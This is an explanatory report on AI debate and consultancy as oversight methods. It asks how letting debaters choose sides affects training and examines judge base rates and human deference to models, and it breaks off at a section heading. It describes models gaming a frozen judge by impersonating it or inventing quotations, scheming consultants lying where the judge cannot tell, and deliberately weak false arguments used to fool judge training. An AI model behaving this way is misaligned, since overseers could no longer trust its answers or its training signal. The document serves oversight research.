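# Letting AI debaters choose their side: what training signal is lost

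## What does it mean to let an AI debater choose its side?

AI debate is a method of training language models on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two models, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge decides which answer is right, or how likely each is to be right, and a training algorithm turns that verdict into a reward, so the debaters learn to write what wins. Researchers also stage debates between models that are already trained, to see whether the judge reaches better answers. The original proposal was about training, which is also where the choice of sides matters most.

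*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a gap in the usual ways of teaching a model what people want. A person can demonstrate a task or, failing that, rate the model's attempt. Neither works once the task is so hard that an answer with a hidden flaw looks like a good one. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed and need criticism in turn. In a debate, the models continue this exchange until they have narrowed their disagreement to something the judge can check.

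Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

An example from the paper shows how debate can help a limited judge settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob names the quarter with a false count, and so on until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty halvings. Alice's best move is to give the true count at the start, because Bob then has no false count to point to. In complexity theory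 terms, debate lets a judge limited to computations of manageable (polynomial) length decide any question in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Without an opponent, the same judge could only verify answers that come with a short proof. The authors offer this as an analogy and don't expect real training to reach the limit.

"AI safety via debate" argues that if both debaters play optimally, the game should produce honest information well beyond what the judge could work out alone. This rests on a claim the paper treats as empirical, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Optimal play here means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither debater could do better by changing only its own. The hope is that in this equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The argument doesn't show whether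 training reaches that equilibrium or stays there.

Irving and colleagues suggested approximating optimal play through self-play, the technique behind game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. Copies of one model take both roles, and each improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder. For a current example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The rest of this report calls Alice's role the proposer and Bob's the critic. A smaller model judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The model plays Alice in about half of each training batch and Bob in the other half, and both halves update the same weights.

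### Five ways of deciding who defends what

Suppose a debater is asked "Is 9,991 a prime number?" and knows that it isn't, because 97 × 103 = 9,991. The judge can multiply but would not find the factors unaided. A debater defending "prime" might claim that no prime up to 99 divides 9,991, which is false but sounds like the result of a careful check.

Under *assigned sides*, the experimenter decides which answer each debater defends, so one of them has to argue that 9,991 is prime. Most experiments before 2026 assigned sides, and some still do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, gives each model a statement to defend and instructs it not to concede.

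In *open debate*, one debater chooses an answer and the other must argue against it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name, and calls the first debater the protagonist and the second the antagonist. The debaters in its version didn't actually choose, because it reused debates with assigned sides. It counted as the protagonist whichever debater defended the answer that the same model gives when asked the question directly. The DeepMind training runs of 2026 are also open debate, but instead of an antagonist with a rival answer, they have a critic who attacks the solution.

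In *fully open debate*, both debaters choose their answers, and they may choose the same one. The 2018 rules work this way and explicitly allow the two opening answers to match. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues left fully open debate to future work. The design in *When does debate help a weak judge?* comes close, because the critic reasons about the proposer's solution before deciding whether to agree or disagree.

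The last two arrangements have no opponent. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an assigned answer, usually picked at random, before a judge who may be able to question the model. In *open consultancy*, the model picks the answer itself.

The table applies all five to the question about 9,991. The rewards are invented for illustration. Except in fully open debate, each debater's reward is the probability the judge finally assigns to its side.

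| Arrangement | What the judge hears | Who earns what |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | One debater gives the factors 97 and 103; the other has to claim that no prime up to 99 divides the number | 0.9 for "not prime", 0.1 for "prime" |
| Open debate | The first debater chooses "not prime" and gives the factors; the second has to object | 0.9 for the first debater, 0.1 for the second |
| Fully open debate | Both debaters choose "not prime" and give the factors | The answers no longer separate the two; under the 2018 rules the judge still names one winner, for the more useful true statement |
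| Consultancy | A coin toss decides whether the judge hears the factors or only the false claim | 0.95 when the consultant has to defend "not prime", 0.6 when it has to defend "prime" |
| Open consultancy | The consultant chooses "not prime" and gives the factors | 0.95 |

On this question, open debate looks almost the same as debate with assigned sides, because only the first debater chooses. If it argues for the truth, the second must still argue for the falsehood. The false argument disappears only in fully open debate, where both debaters may choose, and in open consultancy. "Letting debaters choose" can therefore mean letting one debater choose or letting both, and much of what follows depends on which is meant.

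A debater's instructions don't always make clear which kind of protocol is being used. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried two prompts for Bob. In one, they told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice's solution. In the other, which they call "Honest Broker", they told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, which seems to allow him to agree. But Bob's reward was one minus Alice's under both prompts, so he lost reward whenever he helped the judge see that she was right. I would classify the protocol by its rewards, which makes both versions open debate.

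### Why designers want the model to choose

A deployed model has to come up with its own answer. Irving and colleagues noted that there is no need to hold the debate after training, since one can stop once the model has stated its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton agree in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the DeepMind paper of the same name. At deployment they keep only Alice's first response, and they accept that Bob may lie during training as long as that response is correct.

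If that first response is what matters, the reward has to train it, and under assigned sides it doesn't. The model can learn to argue better for whatever answer the experimenter gives it, but winning or losing can't improve its choice of answer because it never made one. In a reply to Roger's post *Open consultancy*, one of the researchers behind the earlier debate and consultancy experiments argued that the reward for winning should feed back into whatever part of the model decides the answer, so that the model learns to pick the answer the judge will find most convincing.

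The table shows why one might expect that answer to be the true one. A consultant earns 0.95 for defending "not prime" and 0.6 for defending "prime", so a model trained to convince the judge should drift towards "not prime", whatever its other inclinations. The same incentive pushes the model towards the lie whenever the judge finds the lie more convincing, so Roger's case for open consultancy depends on the truth usually being more convincing.

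When both debaters can choose their sides, neither is required to mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons for optimism, under the heading "No one is forced to lie". Open debate loses part of this advantage, because a critic facing a correct answer can win only by misleading the judge.

Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a research programme at New York University and the AI company Anthropic in which the experimenters tell each debater which of two answers to defend. A listener asked why they didn't copy peer review, where an author argues for something he believes and the reviewer only probes it. Bowman replied that this works for people because we can usually assume they believe what they set out to argue. He did not want to assume that a language model would pick the side its evidence best supports, and he thought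 debate was closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. He expected models to get more leeway once debates move from two-choice to open-ended questions.

Researchers also assign sides to measure how well debate works. In their experiments, Irving and colleagues made one player honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy and a well-trained debater would find it. They also had a reason specific to human debaters, since two people free to choose might both tell the truth out of habit. The reply to Roger gives another reason. If a model is right 90% of the time when it chooses freely, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, which makes it hard to tell whether the debate helped. If the model is instead equally likely to be assigned the right or wrong side, always agreeing scores only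 50%, and the debate's contribution is easier to see.

### The argument against free choice

The argument also requires distinguishing a frozen judge, which keeps the same weights while the debaters train, from a trained one. The DeepMind runs used a frozen judge, as did the small experiment in the 2018 paper, where the judge had already learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two players, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing six pixels of an image, and the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% on random pixels. Irving and colleagues warned against training the judge and players together in such a test, because that assumes knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without.

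A trained judge is itself updated on debates about questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan (2023) used one in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. His debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read, and each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other. Meanwhile, the judge learned to predict the correct answer from the two arguments. Bowman explained that the plan is to train judges extensively where people can check the answers, then rely on them where people can't. A human judge who is told after each debate whether she got it right is also a trained judge.

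The argument against free choice has three parts, all of which apply even if free choice succeeds in getting debaters to pick the truth. First, if debaters nearly always choose the true answer, a judge trained on their debates can do well by trusting whatever they choose, so it never learns to catch a lie. Second, if copies of one model can both choose, they will tend to choose the same answer, which leaves self-play without an opponent to find the flaws. Third, when a debater already answers a question correctly every time, all its attempts earn about the same reward, and because training relies on differences in reward between attempts, it has almost nothing to reinforce.

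The part about the judge applies only if the judge is trained too, because a frozen judge's skills stay the same whatever it reads during the debaters' training. The part about opposition applies only when both debaters can choose their side.

Different writers raised these ideas for different reasons. Roger, who favours free choice, warns in an appendix that a judge trained alongside an open consultant could end up trusting it completely. The consultant would then receive the maximum reward every time and stop changing. His warning covers the judge and some of the reward problem. The researcher who replied to him worried that judges would defer too early to a model that has become fairly trustworthy. The oldest version is a parenthetical remark in the 2018 paper about what unstable training might look like. Agents might learn to be honest, "forget how to defend against dishonesty", and then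 lose to the next dishonest strategy that arises.

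## When does free choice remove false arguments from training?

All three parts of the argument assume that debaters who can choose their side will nearly always choose the true one. But a debater rewarded for winning should choose the side it expects to win with. That is the true side only if the debater knows which answer is true and can defend it more convincingly than the false one. Where either condition fails, free choice leaves false arguments in the training data, so the problems that free choice is supposed to cause are smaller.

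Debaters often don't know the answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 1.5, a model from 2024, to pick one of two answers without debate. It was right on 88% of questions about an article it could read, 84% of text-only questions in areas such as mathematics and logic, and 71% of questions with images. If it had always argued for the answer it gave, it would have defended a false one on 12% to 29% of questions. Newer models would do better on those datasets, but designers want to use debate on questions at the limit of a model's ability, where errors will still be common.

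Models also don't always argue for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the views of four models on 145 moral and opinion questions. They then told each model to persuade a judge, described the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite view, and let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the judge's presumed view, but rarely switched when the judge wasn't described. This is consistent with models picking the side they expect to win with, although these models were prompted to persuade the judge and weren't trained on the judge's verdicts.

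Their expectations may have been poor. The actual judge, a smaller model told to stay objective, rated all four as more persuasive when they defended their original view. Some of that advantage could come from the judge's own opinions, since on a typical question it favored the same side in 78% to 86% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. The questions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether true answers are more persuasive than false ones.

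### Roger's condition

Roger's *Open consultancy* states the premise as an inequality. For a given question, let T be how convincing the judge finds the model's best case for the true answer, and let F be the same for the false answer. A model that knows both numbers and maximises its reward picks the true answer if and only if T is greater than F. Roger recommends the method even for a model that may be scheming (secretly working against its developers), because training should push it towards the truth too.

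Suppose T is 0.8 and F is 0.7. Under assigned sides, the judge hears one case at a time. If she accepts anything above 0.5, she accepts both cases and is right half the time. To do better, she would have to know that true cases usually score 0.8 and treat a 0.7 as suspicious. An open consultant gets 0.1 more reward for defending the truth, so it makes the comparison for her. Roger therefore takes the consultant's choice as the final answer and uses the judge only to produce the reward.

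If T and F are equal, both answers earn the same reward, so a scheming consultant can pick the false one every time without losing reward. Assigned consultancy would be right half the time on such a question. Roger replies that anyone who knew the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart should toss a coin instead of consulting a model. In practice, one may not know this. He also mentions a failure that the inequality doesn't cover. A model might avoid trying its best honest arguments during training, and training can only reinforce what the model tries.

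### How a bad judge can still train an honest consultant

The consultant can choose the truth every time even if T doesn't exceed F on every question. Roger shows this with two toy models in which open consultancy beats debate even though the judge is close to useless.

One example has a noisy judge. The true case has an average convincingness of ε and the false case an average of −ε, and each gets a random error with a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. Roger assumes that a debate compares the two scores. If ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the gap between them averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the truth wins only about 56% of debates. An open consultant can't foresee the errors, so it can compare only the averages, and it argues for the truth on every question.

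This result weakens quickly if the consultant can predict part of the judge's error. With the same numbers, a consultant that can predict 1% of the variance in each score prefers the false side on about 8% of questions. At 10%, it prefers the false side on about a third of them. If it can predict all of the variance, it picks the true side on 56% of questions, no better than debate. The effect is smaller when the truth has a larger edge. With ε = 1, even a consultant that predicts every error picks the true side on 92% of questions.

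Roger calls his assumption of unpredictable noise somewhat unrealistic, though he expected models of the size then in use to be bad at predicting when a false answer would convince the judge. He gave a 0.7 probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on a standard reading-comprehension test. But a model trained against a frozen judge gets a lot of practice at predicting that judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless designers add something to prevent this.

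In Roger's other toy model, the debaters support their answers with quotations from a large collection of texts, but the judge reads only Spanish. When she can read a quotation supporting the true answer, she is certain of that answer. Otherwise she gives each side a 50% chance of being right. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, debate gets the right answer on 2% of the questions and on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 51%.

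The consultant doesn't know which language the judge reads, so to the consultant she seems to recognise the truth sometimes, at random. A true case earns 1 on 2% of questions and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.51. If she rejects false cases whenever she can read the text, a false case averages 0.49. The consultant should therefore defend the truth on every question, in case she can read the text. This result again depends on the consultant's ignorance. Once it works out that she reads only Spanish, the two sides earn the same on 98% of questions, and the reward no longer gives it a reason to be honest on those.

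### Does truth have the edge without an opponent?

Akbir Khan, first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), objected that Roger treats convincingness as a property of the argument when it also depends on the protocol. His example is whether the square root of 3 is rational. One can write a plausible argument for either answer, and a non-expert judge who hears only one would probably accept it. In a debate she hears both, and comparing them helps her reject the false one.

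Khan adds that the two scores in a debate must sum to 1, while in consultancy they are separate, so a judge might give 0.8 to each argument about the square root. The hope that truth is easier to defend comes from debate, and he sees no reason to expect T to exceed F without an opponent. If F is higher, assigned consultancy is better, because a scheming consultant with a free choice will mislead whenever it can. The noisy-judge model also assumes that two arguments are as convincing side by side as they are alone, which leaves out the main benefit debate is supposed to provide.

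Debate can favour the truth because the honest debater gets to point out the false step. The sum alone doesn't favour it, since a judge could just as well give 0.6 to the lie and 0.4 to the truth. Roger largely agreed. He expected open consultancy to do worse than debate for very capable models, in large part because interactions between arguments often matter. He thought it unclear when these interactions start to matter and for which tasks, and said experiments would have to settle it. He also conceded that he might have overstated the advantage over assigned consultancy, but still thought people should be able to identify questions on which the judge has no signal.

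Experiments with assigned consultancy give some evidence on T and F. When consultants defend true and false answers equally often, the judge's acceptance rate for true cases exceeds her rate for false ones by twice her accuracy minus 1. In Khan's study, judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Their 78% accuracy in consultancy implies that, without an opponent, they accepted true cases about 56 percentage points more often than false ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges accepted 74% of the true cases that AI consultants made and 13% of the false ones.

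So truth had an advantage in these settings, contrary to the strongest reading of Khan's objection. However, both studies used questions about a text, where an honest consultant can often quote the passage that settles the question. The 2023 paper also attributes part of its result to AI consultants that were much worse at arguing convincingly for the wrong answer, and later models may not have that weakness.

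An average advantage can also hide how judges do on the questions that matter most here. When consultants in a study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues defended the answer that the model itself would have given, judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. The researchers suspect that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, the judge is least able to correct a consultant that chooses its own side when that consultant is wrong.

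Training can also change the balance. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained Alice without Bob to criticise her, which amounts to open consultancy with open-ended answers and a frozen judge. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. In a separate run, they instructed her to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but with training she went back to solving the problems correctly. This is much what Roger's argument predicts for a model with bad intentions, though following a prompt is a mild version of those.

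The later fall in accuracy is closer to what Khan feared. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. This trick works as well for a false answer as for a true one, so it can reduce the lead of T over F. Alice may have been learning to persuade instead of learning mathematics, so the fall doesn't show that she chose answers she knew to be false. The researchers say they don't have a detailed explanation.

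### Counting the false arguments

To see how many false arguments each arrangement removes, suppose a debater with a free choice picks the true answer to 95% of 10,000 yes/no questions. The other 5% may be honest mistakes or lies. Each debater or consultant makes one case per question. Assume for now that the two debaters in fully open debate make their errors independently. The base rate in the table is the share of cases that defend the true answer.

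| Arrangement | Cases the judge hears | False cases | Base rate | Who makes the false cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 10,000 | about 5,000 | 50% | The consultant, when the coin toss assigns it the false side |
| Open consultancy | 10,000 | 500 | 95% | The consultant, when it chooses wrongly |
| Assigned debate | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% | The debater with the false side |
| Open debate | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% | The second debater in 9,500 debates, the first in 500 |
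| Fully open debate | 20,000 | 1,000 | 95% | Either debater |

The 1,000 false cases in fully open debate come from two kinds of question. On 950 questions the debaters disagree, and the judge hears one false case and one true case (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 10,000). On 25 questions both debaters are wrong, and she hears two false cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000). On the remaining 9,025 questions, both cases are true.

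Free choice therefore removes most false arguments from training in open consultancy and fully open debate, but open debate keeps as many as assigned debate and changes only who makes them. That change could still matter if a judge in training can see which debater chose, because she could be right 95% of the time by always siding with that debater.

The count for open debate is based on the assumption that the second debater defends a rival answer. A critic who only attacks a solution can sometimes object without saying anything false. In the DeepMind runs, Bob often pointed to steps that Alice really had skipped, though against a weakened judge he also invented quotations. He frequently conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even under the "Honest Broker" prompt. So the objections in open debate may be missing at the start of training and appear as the critic learns what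 is rewarded.

The figures also depend on the 95% accuracy. If accuracy were 71%, as it was for Gemini Pro 1.5 on questions with images, an open consultant would argue for a wrong answer on 2,900 questions. Two free debaters with independent errors would disagree on about 4,100 questions and both be wrong on about 840. The argument against free choice is therefore strongest on questions that the debaters already answer well.

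### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so their errors are probably not independent. Carro and colleagues measured models' beliefs by asking each model every question six times. The average they report for GPT-4o is equivalent to a five-to-one split on about four of 145 questions and unanimous answers on the rest. At that rate, two randomly chosen answers to the same question would differ less than 1% of the time. But the researchers had already dropped questions where rewording changed a model's answer, so copies would probably disagree more on harder or less settled material.

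Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so better debaters may not disagree more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

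If two debaters are each wrong on 5% of the 10,000 questions and their errors have correlation r, they disagree on 950 × (1 − r) questions. If r is 0.77, they would disagree on about 220 questions and both be wrong on about 390, compared with 950 and 25 if their errors were independent. The 0.77 is only illustrative because it comes from probability forecasts by different models, and r is likely to be higher for copies of one model. With perfectly correlated errors, the debaters would never disagree and would both be wrong on 500 questions.

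The total stays at 1,000 false cases at any correlation between the debaters' errors, but fewer of them are opposed as the correlation rises. With independent errors, 950 of the 1,000 are opposed by a debater defending the true answer. At a correlation of 0.77, only about 220 are, and the other 780 come from debates where both debaters defend the same false answer.

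## Can a judge learn to catch lies it rarely sees?

If a consultant chooses its own side and is right 95% of the time, only 500 of every 10,000 cases the judge reads are false. The judge can then reach 95% accuracy by accepting every case.

In the appendix to *Open consultancy*, Roger warned that such a judge could end up trusting the consultant completely, which would leave training nothing to reinforce. This can happen without the judge making a mistake, because it learns to predict which cases are true, and a consultant that is nearly always right deserves high scores. But the judge would also give high scores to a lie if the consultant started lying again.

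### What a high base rate does to the reward

By Bayes' rule, the reward for honesty shrinks quickly as lies become rarer. After the judge reads a case, the odds that it is true are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the case. Suppose the evidence favours a true case by 5 to 1 and counts against a lie by 5 to 1. If 50% of cases are true, the odds start at 1 to 1. A true case ends at 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, and a lie ends at 1 to 5, or 0.17. If 95% of cases are true, the odds start at 19 to 1. A true case then ends at 95 to 1, or 0.99, but a lie ends at 19 to 5, so the judge still gives it a probability of 0.79.

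| Base rate | Score for a true case | Score for a lie | Extra reward for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, and only the judge's prior changes. Once the base rate of true claims passes 83%, a judge that accepts any claim it gives a probability above 0.5 accepts the lie.

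These scores are for typical cases, but some true cases look weak and some lies look sound. If the judge's only evidence is a clue that misleads it one time in six, the clue has a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1. The average reward for telling the truth is then two-thirds of the figure in the last column, or 0.44 at a base rate of 50%, 0.13 at 95% and 0.03 at 99%.

The truth still earns more reward in every row, so a consultant that knew the exact scores would still choose it. But a small difference is easy to miss when the reward comes from a few sampled verdicts. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each case, as in the DeepMind runs, and each vote accepts the case with the probability in the table. If all eight votes accept a lie, it earns as much as the truth could. This happens to about 15% of lies at a base rate of 95%, and about 67% at a base rate of 99%.

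Part of this problem comes from rewarding the consultant on a probability scale. Roger suggests that log-odds are the natural scale for rewarding convincingness. On that scale, a higher base rate adds the same amount to every score, so the true case in the example scores 3.2 (twice the natural logarithm of 5) higher than the lie whether the base rate is 50% or 99%.

### Correcting the base rate doesn't teach the judge to read evidence

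The same property makes a judge's scores easy to correct. At a base rate of 95%, the prior log-odds are ln 19, or about 2.9. Subtracting 2.9 from the judge's log-odds turns its 0.99 back into 0.83 and its 0.79 back into 0.17. Anyone who knows the base rate can do this without retraining the judge.

The correction works only if the judge can already tell true cases from lies. Suppose a judge has learned only to trust the consultant and gives every case a probability of 0.95. Subtracting 2.9 from its log-odds leaves it at about 0.5 for true cases and lies alike. Before the correction, accuracy on the consultant's cases doesn't distinguish this judge from the one that reads the evidence, because both accept every case and are right 95% of the time.

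A high base rate also reduces how much the judge gains from learning the difference. At a base rate of 50%, learning to use the clue that misleads one time in six raises the judge's accuracy from 50% to 83%, but at 95% it doesn't raise accuracy at all. A judge trained on probabilities still gains something, because the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct outcome. Using the clue cuts the average penalty by 0.24 at a base rate of 50%, 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%. The gain at 99% is therefore about a twentieth of the gain under assigned sides.

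Reweighting the examples restores this incentive. If each of the 500 false cases counts 19 times, they weigh as much as the 9,500 true ones. But the judge still sees only 500 different false cases. Suppose one lie in a hundred relies on a fabricated quotation. When sides are assigned, the judge sees about 50 such lies in 10,000 consultancies. When the consultant chooses its side, the judge sees about 5, or about 1 if the consultant is right 99% of the time. Giving those five more weight might only lead the judge to memorise them.

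The remaining false cases are also not a random sample. If most of the 500 are honest mistakes, the judge may learn to spot bad reasoning but still miss deliberate deception. But a lie that the consultant chose because it expected to win exposes one of the judge's weak points, and may teach the judge more than a lie the experimenter assigned at random.

How much this matters depends on what the judge can do before training starts. A judge built from a language model may already recognise many bad arguments. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ran simulations in which one model questions another about its answer. In two stress tests, they told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioning model rejected most of these defences. Their other results were less encouraging, since the answers it accepted without revision were more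 accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. If a judge starts with this much skill, training on mostly true cases only has to preserve it. That is probably easier than building the skill from 500 examples, though a judge rewarded for agreeing might lose it.

### People defer to a model that is usually right

Roger's own answer to the problem of full trust is for the judge to score each case as if the experimenter, rather than the consultant, had chosen the side. For a model judge, this is close to subtracting the prior log-odds from its scores. A human judge would have to ignore the consultant's record while reading its argument, and experiments suggest that people find this hard.

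In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first gave their own probabilities for the answers, then talked freely with GPT-3.5, knowing it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

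Participants started at 55% accuracy and ended at 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. The average probability they gave to those answers rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Participants correctly answered only 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model itself switched to the correct answer, so the success owed little to the participant. In 40 others, the participant drew contradictory information out of the model, worked out the answer from several lines of questioning, or both.

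Their probabilities also show how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, the conversation multiplied a participant's odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Trust in the model's record raises both numbers by the same factor, so their ratio, about 2, measures only this ability. In the worked example above, the ratio is 25 because a true case multiplies the odds by 5 and a lie divides them by 5.

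The participants could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so deferring to it was a sensible way to get answers right. Knowing that a model is right three times out of four multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 3, and the participants rarely found evidence strong enough to outweigh that. But a judge who defers for this reason gives the model no incentive to be right, even if her own accuracy is good.

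Half the participants had first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made them defer to the model less. Their odds on its answer rose by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5 for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although this finding was exploratory and their overall accuracy was not reliably higher. So a case against the model's answer seems to help a judge who already expects the model to be right, which is a point in favour of protocols that require someone to object.

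More time and better pay didn't solve the problem. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, concentrates on a second experiment, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave a probability, read an answer with reasoning from a 2023 version of GPT-4, gave another probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. The model was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model to help them check its answer.

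Accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it. Participants were more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Some had hardly questioned the answer to begin with. One, unable to settle a legal question, leaned towards the model because "more often than not, AI is correct". Others found nothing that contradicted the model and took that as support for its answer. Recchia and colleagues found the same rise in confidence in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

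This is harder to defend as sensible deference, because someone who reads evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as she learns more about it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. It is also possible that web searches mislead people on the same questions that misled GPT-4. The help was often poor too, since experts thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

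A comparison group of ten people did the same task with web search and no AI, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first held the 106 back, but the model's help didn't noticeably raise average accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants were partly answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Harder questions would also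 produce longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this. But if they are right, the advantage of working together would shrink as models come to know everything their judges know.

None of these experiments trained judges with feedback over thousands of cases, so they don't show how a judge would develop with that training. But the judges deferred substantially to the model even when it was right only 75% of the time, far below the base rates at which Roger's problem becomes serious.

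### Giving the judge more lies to learn from

In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposes training the judge separately, on questions that resemble the ones of interest but have known answers. The experimenter trains a consultant to argue for a randomly chosen side of each question, and trains the judge to predict whether that side is correct. Half the assigned sides are wrong, so the judge has to read the evidence to do well. Because the consultant is trained at the same time, its lies should improve as the judge does. The judge can then score an open consultant on the questions of interest without taking the consultant's choice of side as evidence.

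The recipe restores the number of lies, but they may not resemble the ones the judge will need to catch. People know the answers to the training questions, usually because they can check them, and lies about such questions may look different from lies that nobody can check. Another problem, which Recchia and colleagues note, is that a model told to argue for a wrong answer may do it badly, particularly if earlier training rewarded it for being truthful. A scheming model might even argue the false side badly on purpose while the judge is learning, and save its better lies for later.

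Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method for deciding when to accept a model's output relies on labelled examples, its guarantee is only as good as the match between those examples and the cases it later meets. They prefer checks whose chance of exposing a false claim follows from the structure of the task. For example, the earlier claim that no prime up to 99 divides 9,991 is false because 97, one of the 25 such primes, does divide it. A judge who tries one of the 25 at random has a 1 in 25 chance of exposing the claim, however persuasive the debater is and however few lies the judge has seen, and trying all 25 is certain to expose it. This works only where someone can break the claim into checks with a known chance of catching an error, and most questions about law or medicine are harder to break down this way.

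Even a few lies that the judge misses could lead debaters to make many more mistakes as they learn. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn from the verdicts what their judge counts as proof. They construct problems that a learner can master with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes any learner makes grows at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the correct answer after each attempt, k errors in those answers need not add many more than k mistakes when k is large. The constructed problems are worst cases built for a proof, and wrong verdicts may do less harm in real training.

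The researcher who replied to Roger preferred a different way to keep false cases in training, in which the model debates its chosen answer against the answer it predicts is next most likely to win. On a yes/no question, this puts a false case in every debate. But the researcher also suggested that the judge could see the model's predicted chance of winning with each answer. A judge who sees those predictions can pick the answer with the higher predicted chance, and if that answer is right 95% of the time, she has the same shortcut as before.

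The reply recognises this danger and suggests concentrating supervision on the cases where the model is wrong, which would bring the judge's prior back towards 50/50. This is easy when the answers are known. If a model answers 10,000 questions with 95% accuracy, one can train the judge on the 500 it got wrong and 500 of those it got right. The false answers are then ones the model really would defend, which Roger's recipe can't guarantee. When the answers aren't known, a supervisor has to guess where the errors are, and looking for disagreement between copies of the model will miss the errors they share.

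The model also makes fewer such errors as it improves. Collecting 5,000 of them takes 100,000 questions with known answers if the model is right 95% of the time, and 500,000 if it is right 99% of the time. Assigning the model the false side on half the questions produces as many examples from 10,000 questions, but it trains the judge on lies that the model might never have chosen to tell.

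## Does lying return when the judge stops checking?

The strongest reply to the argument about the judge is that the problem corrects itself. If the judge gets worse at catching lies, training starts to reward lying, so the debater lies more often. The judge then sees many lies in training and relearns how to catch them. On this view, lies stay rare only while the judge can catch them, and nobody needs to add false arguments to the training data by hand.

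### The reply as an inspection game

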